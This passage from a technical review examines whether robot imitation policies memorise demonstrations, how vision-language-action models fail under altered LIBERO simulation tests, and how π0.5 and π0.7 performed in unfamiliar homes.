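If a diffusion policy works like a lookup table, an actual table should be able to replace it. He et al. built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). A small network converts the camera images, and optionally the gripper's position, into a short list of numbers called an embedding. The network learns to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same frame and dissimilar embeddings to different frames. At run time, ALT finds the stored frame whose embedding is most similar to that of the current frame, and the robot executes the actions that followed the stored frame in the demonstration. The robot can still react to changes because ALT looks up a new action sequence as the scene develops.

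With the cup at familiar positions, both ALT and the diffusion policy succeeded in every attempt. ALT took up 45.5 megabytes and needed about 0.009 seconds per prediction, while the diffusion policy took up 5.3 gigabytes and needed 2.65 seconds. ALT was therefore roughly 300 times faster, but this diffusion policy was slow. Chi and colleagues had reported 0.1 seconds for theirs, which would make ALT about 11 times faster on comparable hardware. A cruder table that compared raw pixels succeeded in only 63.3% of attempts, so the learned embedding was important.

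ALT can also flag a scene when nothing in its memory is similar enough, which a standard diffusion policy can't do. With a similarity threshold of 0.75, it flagged two of the seven distractor scenes and found the right demonstration for the other five. At 0.9, it flagged all seven, including scenes it could have handled.

ALT's success shows that a lookup table is enough for this task. It doesn't prove that the diffusion policy contains one, although the similarity scores make it reasonable to describe the policy's behaviour here as table lookup.

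### Harder tasks and larger models

All of this evidence comes from one task and 30 demonstrations. He et al. caution that the results may not hold for larger datasets, and they expect that more data could move diffusion policies towards real generalisation.

A simple lookup table does poorly on a harder task. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested one on Tool Hang, the simulated precision task. The table combined the actions from the five most similar training states. It succeeded 12% of the time at the best chunk length, compared with 78% for flow-matching policies and 58% for *regression* policies, which output a single best action. Pan and colleagues accept that the lookup account may be true of simpler tasks, such as placing a can. The test isn't decisive against He and colleagues, whose table replays the single best match under a learned measure of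 similarity instead of blending five neighbours. But it does show that combining nearby demonstrations in a simple way isn't enough for precise work.

Pan and colleagues mainly studied why generative policies succeed. The usual explanation is that these policies can represent several valid actions. To test this, the team gave regression policies the same network architectures as flow-matching policies and compared the two on 28 benchmarks. Both did about equally well on most tasks, and the generative policies had a clear advantage only on a few that required high precision.

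Even there, the existence of several valid actions did not explain the advantage. When Pan and colleagues sampled many actions for the same ambiguous state, the samples formed a single cluster. Replacing a random sample with the average of 64 lowered success on Tool Hang only from 80% to 76%. If the policy had learned two distinct grasps, their average should have failed. Pan and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations are so sparse that nearly identical observations rarely come with conflicting actions.

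They attribute the advantage to computing the action in several steps, with a training target for each step and some added noise. A policy that used only two such steps and could not represent a distribution of actions performed about as well as flow matching. On LIBERO-10, it succeeded in 82.2% of rollouts, compared with 81.6% for flow matching and 78.0% for regression.

The benefit seems to come from what these policies do slightly off course. Pan and colleagues disturbed expert trajectories and had each policy choose an action $a$ in the resulting states. They then collected the expert's actions at the nearest training states in a matrix $A$ and calculated

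$$\min_c \|a - Ac\|$$

Pan and colleagues measured the part of a policy's action that no weighted combination of a set of expert actions can produce. This part was smaller for the flow-matching and two-step policies than for regression, even though all had similar errors on held-out data. In a simulated task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, more denoising steps also led to paths that went round the block instead of straight into it. Pan and colleagues call this tendency to stay close to expert behavior *manifold adherence*, and they don't know what causes it.

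Both groups found that generative policies stay close to demonstrated behaviour when the input is unfamiliar. He and colleagues found near-exact copies on a small dataset, while the results on Tool Hang require something more flexible than copying. Staying close to the demonstrations helps when errors are small, because an action that was right a centimetre away is probably still reasonable. It may also limit compounding error, but it is harmful when the new situation requires a movement that nobody demonstrated.

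### Do large models memorise too?

VLAs learn from far more data, but their final training often uses a modest number of demonstrations of a few tasks. *Affordance Field Intervention* (2025) describes "memory traps", in which a VLA in a changed scene keeps moving the gripper along memorised trajectories.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, looked for the cause inside the networks. They recorded a VLA's internal activity during one task, then ran it on another task in a different scene, overwriting part of its activity with the recording at every step. If the recording contained an abstract goal such as "pick up the cup", the robot might look for a cup in the new scene. If it contained a movement to fixed coordinates, the robot should repeat the old path.

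π0.5 repeated the old path. Leaving out near-ties, its actions resembled those of the recorded task more than those of the current one in 99.6% of comparisons. The effect was much weaker in two other VLAs, SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%), where the comparisons were close to an even split. On a real arm controlled by π0.5, Grant and colleagues moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after making the recording. With the recorded activity inserted, the gripper went to the old position in all 50 trials, and closed on empty air or on whatever block happened to be there.

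Grant and colleagues conclude that the models learn movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why they fail when objects move. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Inserting recorded activity into two late layers of the network that generates the actions sent the arm to the object's old position. But the same would happen with a policy that correctly located the object from the image, because it would also have to represent that position somewhere before moving. Without the inserted activity, the real arm went to the moved object. So the result shows where in the network the movement is determined, but not that π0.5 normally fails to use its camera images.

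### Misleading cues in the demonstrations

If a policy selects among remembered movements, it matters which image features determine its choice. In two of He and colleagues' distractor scenes, the policy selected the wrong movement even though the cup had not moved, so something irrelevant in the image must have influenced the choice.

A policy can learn to rely on the wrong cue from its demonstrations. Suppose that every demonstration of grasping a cup by the handle took place under a yellow lamp, and every demonstration of grasping it by the rim took place under a white one. A policy can match these demonstrations perfectly by choosing its grasp from the colour of the light alone. In a kitchen with yellow light, it may then reach for a handle that faces the wall. This is a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that holds in the training data but not in use. Similarly, a vision-language-action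 model (VLA) can ignore its instruction if the scene alone showed which task to do during training.

This is an old problem in imitation learning, known as *causal confusion*. A common example is a car with a dashboard lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on video that includes the lamp can use it to predict braking almost perfectly. But when the policy drives, the lamp stays dark until the policy brakes, so the policy never starts to brake.

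Giving a policy more information can make this worse. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), most VLAs use only the current observation, partly because policies trained on long histories can learn to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action. For example, an arm that was still a moment ago is usually still now, so a policy given past frames can learn to keep the arm still because it was still before. But some information about the past is useful, as with the pauses in Lazzati and colleagues' experiments.

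Inspecting demonstrations one at a time won't reveal a spurious correlation, because each of them may be flawless. Agia therefore developed CUPID, a method that starts from the policy's successes and failures and traces them back to the demonstrations. It estimates how the policy's average result would change if a demonstration $\xi$ had slightly more weight in training:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R_j\, I_j(\xi)$$

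Here $m$ is the number of test rollouts, and $R_j$ is 1 if rollout $j$ succeeded and −1 if it failed. The term $I_j(\xi)$ estimates how much more probable the actions in that rollout would become if training put more weight on the demonstration. It is the sum of the effects of every demonstrated step on every step of the rollout, divided by the rollout's length. Calculating it requires the network's gradients but no retraining. If a demonstration contributes 2 units to actions in successful rollouts and 5 to actions in failed ones, its score is −3 before averaging. Engineers can remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores, or use the scores to select new ones.

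In the lamp example, each time the policy reached for a hidden handle, the failure would count against the demonstrations that taught it to follow the light. Agia reports that CUPID can disentangle spurious correlations in demonstration data using only the outcomes of rollouts, without anyone labelling the misleading cue. But the test rollouts have to expose the problem. If engineers test the policy under the same two lamps with the same pairing of light and grasp, the correlation still holds and there are no failures to trace.

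### Four ways to fail

A success rate doesn't show how a policy fails, and it can hide changes in the attempts that succeed. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) found that on simulated benchmarks, VLAs could succeed as often under altered inputs even when the quality of their movements declined. Researchers who examined the movements have described four recurring kinds of failure.

One response is to switch erratically between plans. A policy may start to pass an obstacle on the left, switch to the right at the next prediction, and hit it. This is possibly because the policy replays movements from its training data. An unfamiliar image may be about equally similar to two training images, so a little noise decides which movement comes next. In Agia's simulations of two mobile robots closing a box, the policy succeeded in 91% of attempts under familiar conditions but 41% with boxes of unfamiliar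 sizes. Agia classifies the failures in these tests as erratic. Huang, Li and colleagues likewise found in *ActProbe* (2026) that repeated changes to the near-term plan and unusually large movements were early signs of failure.

A policy can also carry out the wrong action consistently. Grant and colleagues describe a VLA that had learned to put a can of alphabet soup into a basket. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the policy put the soup on the floor. A monitor can't detect this kind of error from the steadiness of the movement, so it has to compare the movement with the task.

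Stalling is harder to tell from caution, at least at first. A robot may stop because its policy keeps predicting almost no movement, or wait in a position from which the demonstrators always moved on. Grant and colleagues deliberately caused stalling in SmolVLA by overwriting activity in the part of the model that handles images and language. The robot then tended to stall until time ran out. When they overwrote activity in the part that generates actions, it reached for the wrong place instead.

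The remaining kind is drift, in which the robot keeps moving but gradually strays from the task. Agia observed both drifting and stalling in simulated tests, including one in which two mobile robots had to cover an object placed outside the range of positions in the demonstrations. Each step of a drift can look reasonable, so an observer may need to watch for some time before noticing the lack of progress.

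These categories overlap, and a single rollout can pass through several. For example, the arm might hesitate between two cups, commit to the wrong one and then stall with its gripper closed but empty. Agia cautions that the broader division into erratic failures and failures to make progress may not cover every failure.

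## How much success is lost when a simulated task is changed slightly?

In a simulator, researchers can repeat a task thousands of times with a single change and measure how much that change lowers the success rate. Much of this work uses LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks released in 2023. In these tasks, a Franka robot arm with a two-fingered gripper handles objects in view of a fixed camera and another on its wrist.

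The standard test has four suites of ten tasks. In the Spatial suite, the arm always puts a black bowl on a plate, but the bowl starts somewhere different in each task. In the Object suite, the arm puts a different grocery item in a basket in each task. The Goal suite keeps the scene the same and varies the job, such as opening a drawer or putting the bowl on the stove. The Long suite, also called LIBERO-10, has longer jobs, such as putting a mug in the microwave and closing the door. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations, and a full test usually has 50 rollouts per task, or 2,000 in all.

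Scores on LIBERO are now close to the maximum. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.4% for a VLA with 2.4 billion parameters. But such high scores are weak evidence of robustness, because the test scenes are almost the same as the training scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task by its instruction, visual surroundings, objects, starting layout and test for success. Of these, LIBERO changes only the starting layout between training and testing, by amounts too small to notice by eye. A policy that replayed the nearest demonstration with small corrections could therefore do well.

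### When the objects move

LIBERO-PRO makes larger changes. Zhou and colleagues restyled objects, moved them, reworded instructions, set new tasks made of familiar parts, and altered the surroundings. They tested OpenVLA, an early open VLA, along with π0 and its successor π0.5. When they moved the objects in the Goal suite, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, and π0.5 succeeded in 38% of rollouts. In another test, they moved an object gradually farther from its usual place. The success of OpenVLA and π0 collapsed beyond 0.2 units in the simulator's coordinates, while π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4.

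Individual rollouts suggest why success drops. After the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the gripper still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed on air. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the gripper picked up the soup. One policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it failed when a single instruction combined the two tasks.

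Zhou and colleagues conclude that high LIBERO scores largely reflect memorisation. The results with moved objects support this well for OpenVLA and π0. The 38% for π0.5 suggests that it can sometimes adjust its movement to the object's position, though not reliably.

### Which changes cost the most

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs, some of them variants of the same model, changing seven factors one at a time. The average success rate fell by 62 percentage points when the fixed camera had a new viewpoint and by 60 when the arm started in a new pose. It fell by 40 points with sensor noise such as blur or fog, by about 30 with changes to either the object layout or the lighting, by 25 with reworded instructions, and by 23 with new backgrounds.

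Individual models differ widely from these averages. A new camera viewpoint lowered the success rate of one π0 variant by only 19 points but lowered that of another model, UniVLA, by 91. The drop depends heavily on whether the policy also uses the wrist camera, which the viewpoint changes do not affect. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs whole action chunks by regression, succeeded in 59.7% of rollouts under new viewpoints, while a version without the wrist camera succeeded in 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the fixed camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts, but with both cameras black, success fell to nearly zero. Some of the apparent robustness to lighting therefore comes from a second camera that the change barely affects.

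Of the two kinds of layout change, adding unfamiliar objects to the scene did little harm to five of the models, but moving the target object did a lot of harm, which agrees with the results on LIBERO-PRO.

Real kitchens rarely differ from the laboratory in just one way, so Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes. If the effects were independent, a change that leaves 80% of the usual successes and one that leaves 70% would together leave 56%. Measured success was consistently lower than this calculation predicts, so testing changes separately overestimates how well the policy handles them together.

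The published LIBERO-Plus test has 10,030 altered tasks. Fei and colleagues selected them from 14,000 candidates by dropping those that all or most of their models could solve and by balancing the kinds of change. This selection makes differences between models easier to see, but it probably also makes scores lower than they would be on a random sample of such changes.

### Ignored instructions

The small loss from rewording could mean that the policies understand language well, or that they hardly use it. To find out, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction. Its success barely changed on the Object suite but dropped clearly on the Long suite. They then asked for a different item in an unchanged Object scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the rollouts they examined, the arm fetched the original item. Zhou and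 colleagues similarly found that the arm still went for the salad dressing when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd".

The likely cause is a spurious correlation, since the arrangement of the groceries alone can show which item to take. The standard test uses the same arrangements, so it can't reveal this.

A better test keeps the scene fixed and changes only the instruction. Liang and colleagues built one, RoboTwin-Instr, in a different simulator with two-armed robots. Their model, CogACT2, always chose correctly between pressing and lifting a stapler, and lifted the named object 82.5% of the time. But when the instruction gave one of six orders for stacking three coloured blocks, it succeeded in only 10.8% of rollouts, and the nine models they tested ranged from 5.8% to 14.2%. A policy that stacked perfectly but always in the same order would score about 17%, so there is no evidence here that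 any of the models followed the requested order, though some failures may have been stacking errors.

### Training on altered scenes

One remedy is to include the changes in the training data. Fei and colleagues replayed the recorded actions from LIBERO's demonstrations in altered scenes and kept the attempts that still succeeded. They trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 of these successful attempts. The table gives the model's success rate on LIBERO-Plus in per cent.

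| What changes | In the added training data? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | yes | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | no | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Sensor noise | yes | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Object layout | extra objects only | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| Lighting | yes | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Instruction | yes | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Background | yes | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| All tasks | | 67.9 | 79.5 |

The data has these gaps because the team made it by replaying recorded movements. A recorded movement still works when the lighting or camera angle changes, but it usually fails if the arm starts elsewhere or the target has moved. Replay can therefore teach a policy to use the same movement when the scene looks different, but it can't supply the new movements needed when positions change.

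The large gain for cameras was measured at test viewpoints about 5 degrees from the training viewpoints, so it shows only that the network can cover a range of viewpoints once it has examples from that range. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports the same pattern for a world-action model. Training on LIBERO-Plus data raised the model's success under new viewpoints from 58.1% to 95.4%, which accounted for most of the 5.3-point overall gain.

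### Disturbing every part of the control loop

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) disturbed not only cameras and instructions but also the robot's own report of its joint and gripper positions (its *proprioception*), the commands sent to the arm, and the physical scene. They tested 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three severity levels, on all 40 LIBERO tasks with five random seeds, for $40 \times 22 \times 3 \times 5 = 13{,}200$ rollouts per model. Including 200 undisturbed rollouts per model for comparison, the total across seven models is 93,800.

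Without disturbances, the models succeeded in 79% to 97% of rollouts. With them, the average fell to between 39.68% and 62.68%. Chen and colleagues summarise the loss with a *relative robustness* ratio:

$$RR = \frac{SR_{\text{pert}}}{SR_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $SR_{\text{clean}}$ is the success rate without disturbances and $SR_{\text{pert}}$ is the average success rate over all disturbed rollouts. For π0.5 the ratio is $62.68/97.00 = 0.646$, so it succeeded about 65% as often with disturbances as without them. All figures in the table are percentages except the points lost.

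| Model | Clean | Disturbed | Points lost | Relative robustness | Most damaging disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.00 | 62.68 | 34.32 | 64.6 | out-of-focus image |
| TBD-VLA | 95.50 | 59.50 | 36.00 | 62.3 | missing proprioception |
| CogACT | 94.00 | 58.33 | 35.67 | 62.1 | partly blocked view |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.00 | 57.38 | 37.62 | 60.4 | wrong gripper position |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.50 | 48.64 | 43.86 | 52.6 | extra clauses in the instruction |
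| AVA-VLA | 95.00 | 49.67 | 45.33 | 52.3 | extra clauses in the instruction |
| UniVLA | 79.00 | 39.68 | 39.32 | 50.2 | motion blur |

A model's clean success rate is a poor predictor of its disturbed one. GR00T N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95% of clean rollouts, but their success rates under disturbance differed by almost 8 points. Models can also rank differently by points lost than by the share of successes kept. UniVLA lost fewer points than OpenVLA-OFT but kept a smaller share of its successes, because its clean success rate was lower.

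Some disturbances hurt every model. Average relative robustness fell to 33% when 10% to 40% of the image was blocked, to 39% when the reported gripper position and orientation contained errors, and to 48% when commands were delayed. The effect of other disturbances depended more on the model. Motion blur, for example, reduced UniVLA's relative robustness to 2.3% but TBD-VLA's only to about 68%.

Adding clauses to the instruction reduced the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA to almost zero, even though the original request was still there. With one extra clause, the other five models still had success rates of about 60% to 73%. OpenVLA-OFT can do the Object suite without any instruction, but a network that doesn't use the meaning of a sentence can still perform badly when the input looks unlike its training data. LIBERO-Plus also adds irrelevant remarks to some instructions, and OpenVLA-OFT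 completed about 80% of the reworded tasks there, so the failure probably depends on the exact form of the added text.

Testing at several severity levels shows whether a model declines gradually or fails suddenly. As motion blur increased, the relative robustness of π0.5 fell from 67% to 36% and then to 0.5%. When the robot's state (proprioception) was missing all the time, OpenVLA-OFT, AVA-VLA and TBD-VLA fell to 7% or less, while the other four models barely changed from one level to the next. The extra clauses made two models fail even at the mildest level, so higher levels could not make them noticeably worse. Delay made all seven models steadily worse, and with commands five steps late, their relative robustness was between 16% and 45%.

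The low success rates under mild disturbances may be partly due to the test itself. π0.5 succeeded in 97% of rollouts when nothing changed, but in only 60.5% to 76.0% under the mildest version of each of the 22 disturbances. These versions include JPEG compression at quality 90 and image noise of about 1%, which a person would hardly notice. Adding one unrelated object to the scene lowered the success rate to 75.5%, but with five such objects it was 93.0%. Each figure comes from 200 rollouts, so chance can't explain a drop of 20 points. Most of the disturbed rollouts may have something else in common, besides the disturbance, that causes failures.

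The time limit is one possible explanation. Chen and colleagues stopped every rollout after 220 steps, whereas the official LIBERO-Plus protocol allows 520 steps for the Long suite, according to *SimpleMemVLA* (2026). But Chen and colleagues report the same limit for the clean rollouts, so it can't be the whole explanation. The differences between disturbances and between severity levels are probably more trustworthy than the size of the overall loss.

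### Changing the robot instead of the task

In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that success fell much more gradually at first. They kept LIBERO's tasks the same and changed 11 properties of the robot's setup, including how its cameras are mounted, how fast its controller runs and how worn its gripper pads are. Nine models completed 881,500 rollouts at five severity levels. For the eight models that ran all four suites, average success was 93.2% with the normal setup and 91.4% at the mildest level, which included changes such as turning the camera by 2 degrees or moving the robot's base by 1 centimetre. Average success fell to 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest.

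Camera placement mattered most. At the middle level, moving the fixed camera 20 degrees around the workspace reduced success to 44.8%. Cui and colleagues found that a necessary object was out of view in only about 5% of the rollouts with altered cameras. In one condition where all the necessary objects stayed visible, OpenVLA-OFT's success still fell to 23%, so hidden objects did not cause that drop.

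LIBERO-RIG also shows that training on varied scenes can have a narrow benefit. Cui and colleagues compared the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT with the version that Fei and colleagues had trained on altered scenes. Averaged over the five levels, the extra training raised success with a moved camera from 59.0% to 78.7%. It didn't help with faults that leave the images unchanged. When a calibration error rotated every commanded movement, the two versions scored 67.3% and 66.3%, and when the controller ran at the wrong rate, they scored 66.1% and 65.3%. The extra training also didn't help with a twisted wrist camera, which changes the images in a way the training data didn't include.

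The policies learned from a robot that receives 20 commands per second, and they often fail at 5 commands per second because the arm overshoots. At the original rate, the arm completes only about 17% of a requested movement before the next command arrives, so the policies learn to request large movements. At the slower rate, the arm completes about 64% of those large movements, and average success was 15.3%.

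OpenVLA-OFT normally executes eight actions between camera readings, which takes 1.6 seconds at the slow rate. When Cui and colleagues had it read the cameras every 0.4 seconds instead, its success rose from 10% to 80% of its normal level without retraining. Long action chunks again reduced success, this time when the disturbance came from the robot's own timing.

The form of the actions may matter too. X-VLA outputs the position the gripper should reach, whereas most of the other models output a change from its present position. If a calibration error sends the arm in a slightly wrong direction, X-VLA's next command still aims at the same point. It succeeded in 96.8% of rollouts with rotated commands, compared with 97.6% normally, but only 29.5% with a moved camera. X-VLA also differs from the other models in its training data and chunk length, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

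### Scores one year later

When LIBERO-Plus came out in October 2025, the best model not trained on its changes was OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in 69.6% of rollouts. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA called ABot-M0 on the standard LIBERO demonstrations. It succeeded in 96.75% of rollouts on LIBERO and, without further training, 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus. It did well with new lighting (94.92%) and backgrounds (94.05%), but much less well with new camera viewpoints (65.67%) and starting poses (60.77%).

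Other models have scored higher. ZimaBlue reached 86.7% in September 2026, and CogACT2 reached 94.6% in November, the highest score in Liang and colleagues' comparison. But *Leap-VLA* (2026), also from November, reports a lower score of 69.2% for a model designed for fast control, with 80.4% on the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale and 53.3% on the hardest.

CogACT2 did not train on LIBERO-Plus, but it did train on similar changes. Its pretraining used about 2.5 million robot recordings and a large set of still images into which a computer drew a robot arm. The program chose the arm's starting pose and the camera position at random, then varied brightness, noise and compression. The model had therefore already seen several of the kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus, even if the exact scenes were new. This is a sensible way to build a robust policy, but the 94.6% result mostly measures how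 well the training covered these factors. It is weaker evidence of how the model handles changes that the training left out.

CogACT2 averaged 63.2% on LIBERO-PRO, again the highest score in the comparison. The average covers restyled objects, moved objects, reworded instructions and changed tasks. A policy that always succeeded with restyled objects and reworded instructions but always failed with moved objects and changed tasks would still score 50%. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) lists 82.4% on moved objects and changed tasks alone for a system in which a language model directs a VLA.

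Better use of demonstrations also helps least when the layout changes. *StellaVLA* (2026) describes a policy that receives a structured demonstration as part of its input. Its success rate was 23.5 points higher than a baseline's under new camera viewpoints but only 0.1 points higher when the object layout changed, because the positions in the demonstration no longer matched the scene.

### Why the percentages don't compare

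A single success rate means little on its own because it depends on which changes a test includes and how severe they are. π0.5 scores about 97% on ordinary LIBERO, 84.4% on LIBERO-Plus, 84.6% on LIBERO-RIG, 62.7% on LIBERO-MOR and 58.6% on LIBERO-PRO. The spread comes from differences between the tests, since the policy is the same. For instance, ten of the 22 disturbances in LIBERO-MOR affect the camera images, so a policy that is sensitive to blur does badly there.

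Similar disturbances can give very different results. With random errors of 5 centimetres in the reported gripper position, π0.5 had a success rate of 96.8% in LIBERO-RIG but 31% in LIBERO-MOR. LIBERO-MOR also added larger errors in the gripper's orientation and let the policy execute ten actions between observations instead of five, but it is unclear whether these differences explain the 66-point gap.

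Papers can also use different methods to get scores on the same test. *ELMO* (2026) counts every LIBERO-Plus task equally, which gives ABot-M0 a score of 80.0%, while averaging over the seven factors would give 81.2%. The official instructions for many LIBERO-Plus tasks contain a leftover label that names the change. *ELMO* removes the label, while *SimpleMemVLA* uses the official wording. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a sample of 1,506 of the 10,030 tasks.

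Small gaps between models deserve little weight because LIBERO has only 40 tasks, and rollouts of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. When Cui and colleagues accounted for this, the 95% confidence interval for their middle severity level ran from 74.2% to 78.9%, about twelve times wider than if they had treated every rollout as independent.

All these tests also share the simulator's limits. They use one type of arm, the objects mostly stay still until the robot touches them, and nobody reaches into the scene. Most rollouts contain a single change, and a rollout counts as a success if the objects end up in the right place, however roughly the arm put them there. Tests in real homes are needed to see how much these limits matter.

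An experiment by Cui and colleagues suggests that simplifying a simulated fault can make it seem less harmful than it would be on a real robot. In their main test, they added errors to the gripper position reported to the policy, but the low-level controller still received the true position, and success hardly changed. On a real robot, a faulty joint sensor would give both the wrong position. When the researchers also added errors of 2 centimetres to the controller's estimate, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 96% to 47%.

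## How well do trained robot policies work in homes and scenes they have never seen?

The most direct way to test a policy in unfamiliar conditions is to take the robot to a home that isn't in its training data. Physical Intelligence did this in April 2025 with π0.5, a VLA that researchers have also tested in altered simulations, and tested its successor, π0.7, a year later. In September 2026, the humanoid robot company Figure tested the model Helix 2.5 in 30 homes. The policies often worked, but the tests differ in what was new to the robot and in what counted as success.

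### π0.5 in three new homes

π0.5 controls a wheeled robot with two arms, a torso that moves up and down, and four cameras. The training data closest to the test, recordings from such robots, came from about 100 homes. The other data filled particular gaps. Lightweight arms fixed to tables and counters are easier to carry around, so Black and colleagues could record them in a wider range of homes. Laboratory recordings of other robots added more tasks, such as folding shirts. Captioned web pictures, and others with objects marked in them, showed what household things look like.

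The team also labelled the robot recordings with the step in progress, such as "pick up the pillow". Expert users then guided a trained robot through whole chores by telling it each step in words. The network learned from these examples to break a chore into steps. When it controls a robot, it first writes the next step as text, then generates one second of movement to carry it out.

The test took place in three homes that were not in the training data, with ten trials per task. The robot received an instruction such as "place the dishes in the sink" and worked for about two to five minutes. Scorers awarded points for each step. With four dishes, the robot earned one point for each dish it picked up and another for each dish it put in the sink, for a maximum of eight. The result is the share of possible points earned, which can differ greatly from the success rate. A robot that always moved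 only three of the four dishes would score 75% without ever completing the task.

Black and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded consistently on a variety of tasks in each home. It had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard to open. When wiping up a spill, the arm sometimes blocked the camera's view of the spill. The policy also chose its next step poorly, for example opening and closing the same drawer several times while putting things away.

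### How many training homes does a policy need?

Black and colleagues tested how much the variety of homes mattered by training versions of the model with mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version received the same number of different examples, so the differences between versions reflect the variety of the data rather than the amount. In mock kitchens and bedrooms that no version had trained on, the average score on four chores generally rose with the number of locations.

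Black and colleagues also trained a version on data from the test rooms, to estimate how well the policy could do in familiar rooms. The version trained in 104 locations came close to it, so unfamiliar surroundings were almost no handicap for these chores and rooms. Both versions could still fail at the chores for reasons unrelated to the room. The comparison used mock rooms, but the team found that scores there were representative of those in real homes.

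The web pictures and the data from other robots also improved performance. A version trained without them, only on the mobile-robot data from the 104 locations, did significantly worse. A version trained only on mobile-robot data from the test rooms also did significantly worse.

A second experiment shows what some of the other data contributed. The robot had to pick one named object out of five and put it in a drawer or a sink. The named object was always the farthest away, so a policy that ignored the instruction should have chosen correctly at most about 20% of the time. Some objects, such as tongs and bowls, were of kinds that appear in the robot data, while others, such as a funnel and safety goggles, were not. The table gives percentages.

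| Training data | Familiar kinds: right object chosen | Familiar kinds: success | New kinds: right object chosen | New kinds: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86 | 83 | 94 | 94 |
| Without web data | 86 | 82 | 80 | 74 |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 74 | 67 | 67 | 49 |
| Without stationary arms in other homes | 66 | 57 | 33 | 31 |

Removing the web data lowered the success rate by one percentage point on familiar kinds of object but by 20 points on new kinds. This makes sense if the model had learned from the web what a funnel looks like, though no robot in its training data had held one. Removing the recordings of stationary arms lowered the success rate the most, even though those arms are built differently from the test robot.

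The full model did better on new kinds of object than on familiar ones, but the two tests were not equally hard. The new objects only had to go into a drawer, while half of the familiar set had to go into a sink. Comparing rows in the table is therefore safer than comparing columns.

### New tasks and a new robot for π0.7

π0.5 did familiar chores in unfamiliar homes. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, went further and also tested tasks that they had collected no robot data for, as well as tasks that a particular robot had never been trained to do.

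π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, and its training data include clumsy demonstrations and outright failures. Normally a policy would learn to imitate these too. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. In use, the policy always receives a request for quality 5 and no mistakes. A separate world model can also supply a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which the policy uses as a short-term goal.

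The first tests took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying away an item or cleaning up a spill. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than either π0.5 or an intermediate model, π0.6.

Ai and colleagues also gave instructions that contradict the habits in the training data. In the demonstrations, rubbish always went into the bin and dishes into a tub, so the team asked for the reverse. A policy that picks its task from the scene alone, as OpenVLA-OFT did in simulation, would ignore the request and sort the items as in the demonstrations. π0.7 did much better than the earlier models on this test. In another test, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge after training only on the opposite task, and the generated pictures were critical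 to success.

In the test on a new robot, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. Its folding data came mostly from small, light two-armed robots, and none came from the large arms. It succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who had also never folded a shirt with those arms. On the small robots, operators usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits the large arms better. This is hard to explain as replay of a shirt-folding demonstration, though the policy may have learned the vertical grasp from other tasks it trained on with the large arms.

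π0.7 could do some short new tasks straight away, such as pressing the plunger of a French press or wiping a pair of headphones, but it couldn't do the longer task of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer from a single request. It did far better when a person gave step-by-step instructions ("open the air fryer", "pick up the sweet potato"), while earlier models still did very poorly. The team then used these coaching sessions to train a model that issues the instructions itself, and π0.7 performed about as well with this model as with the human coach. It had learned a long new task without any new demonstrations of the movements, but a person still had to work out the steps.

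Ai and colleagues put success at 60% to 80% on unseen tasks and unseen combinations of task and robot, and often at over 90% on familiar tasks. They also tested whether varied data improved performance. Removing the 20% of robot data with the most varied tasks substantially lowered success on short new tasks. Removing a random 20% did much less harm, so the loss did not come mainly from having less data.

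### Learning from practice as well as demonstrations

Reinforcement learning might improve results in new homes, because a policy that practises also learns to recover from its own mistakes. π0.7 provides some indirect evidence. Its training data included recordings of specialist policies that Physical Intelligence had trained with reinforcement learning to make espresso, fold laundry and build cardboard boxes. The data also included other attempts the company's robots had made during evaluations.

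π0.7 then performed about as well as the specialists on all these tasks, and completed more boxes and more loads of varied laundry per hour. A version trained without the recorded attempts did worse on every one. A general policy can therefore pick up, by imitation, skills that another policy learned from reward. Ai and colleagues think that imperfect attempts also make the policy more robust, because they contain a wider range of situations than clean demonstrations do.

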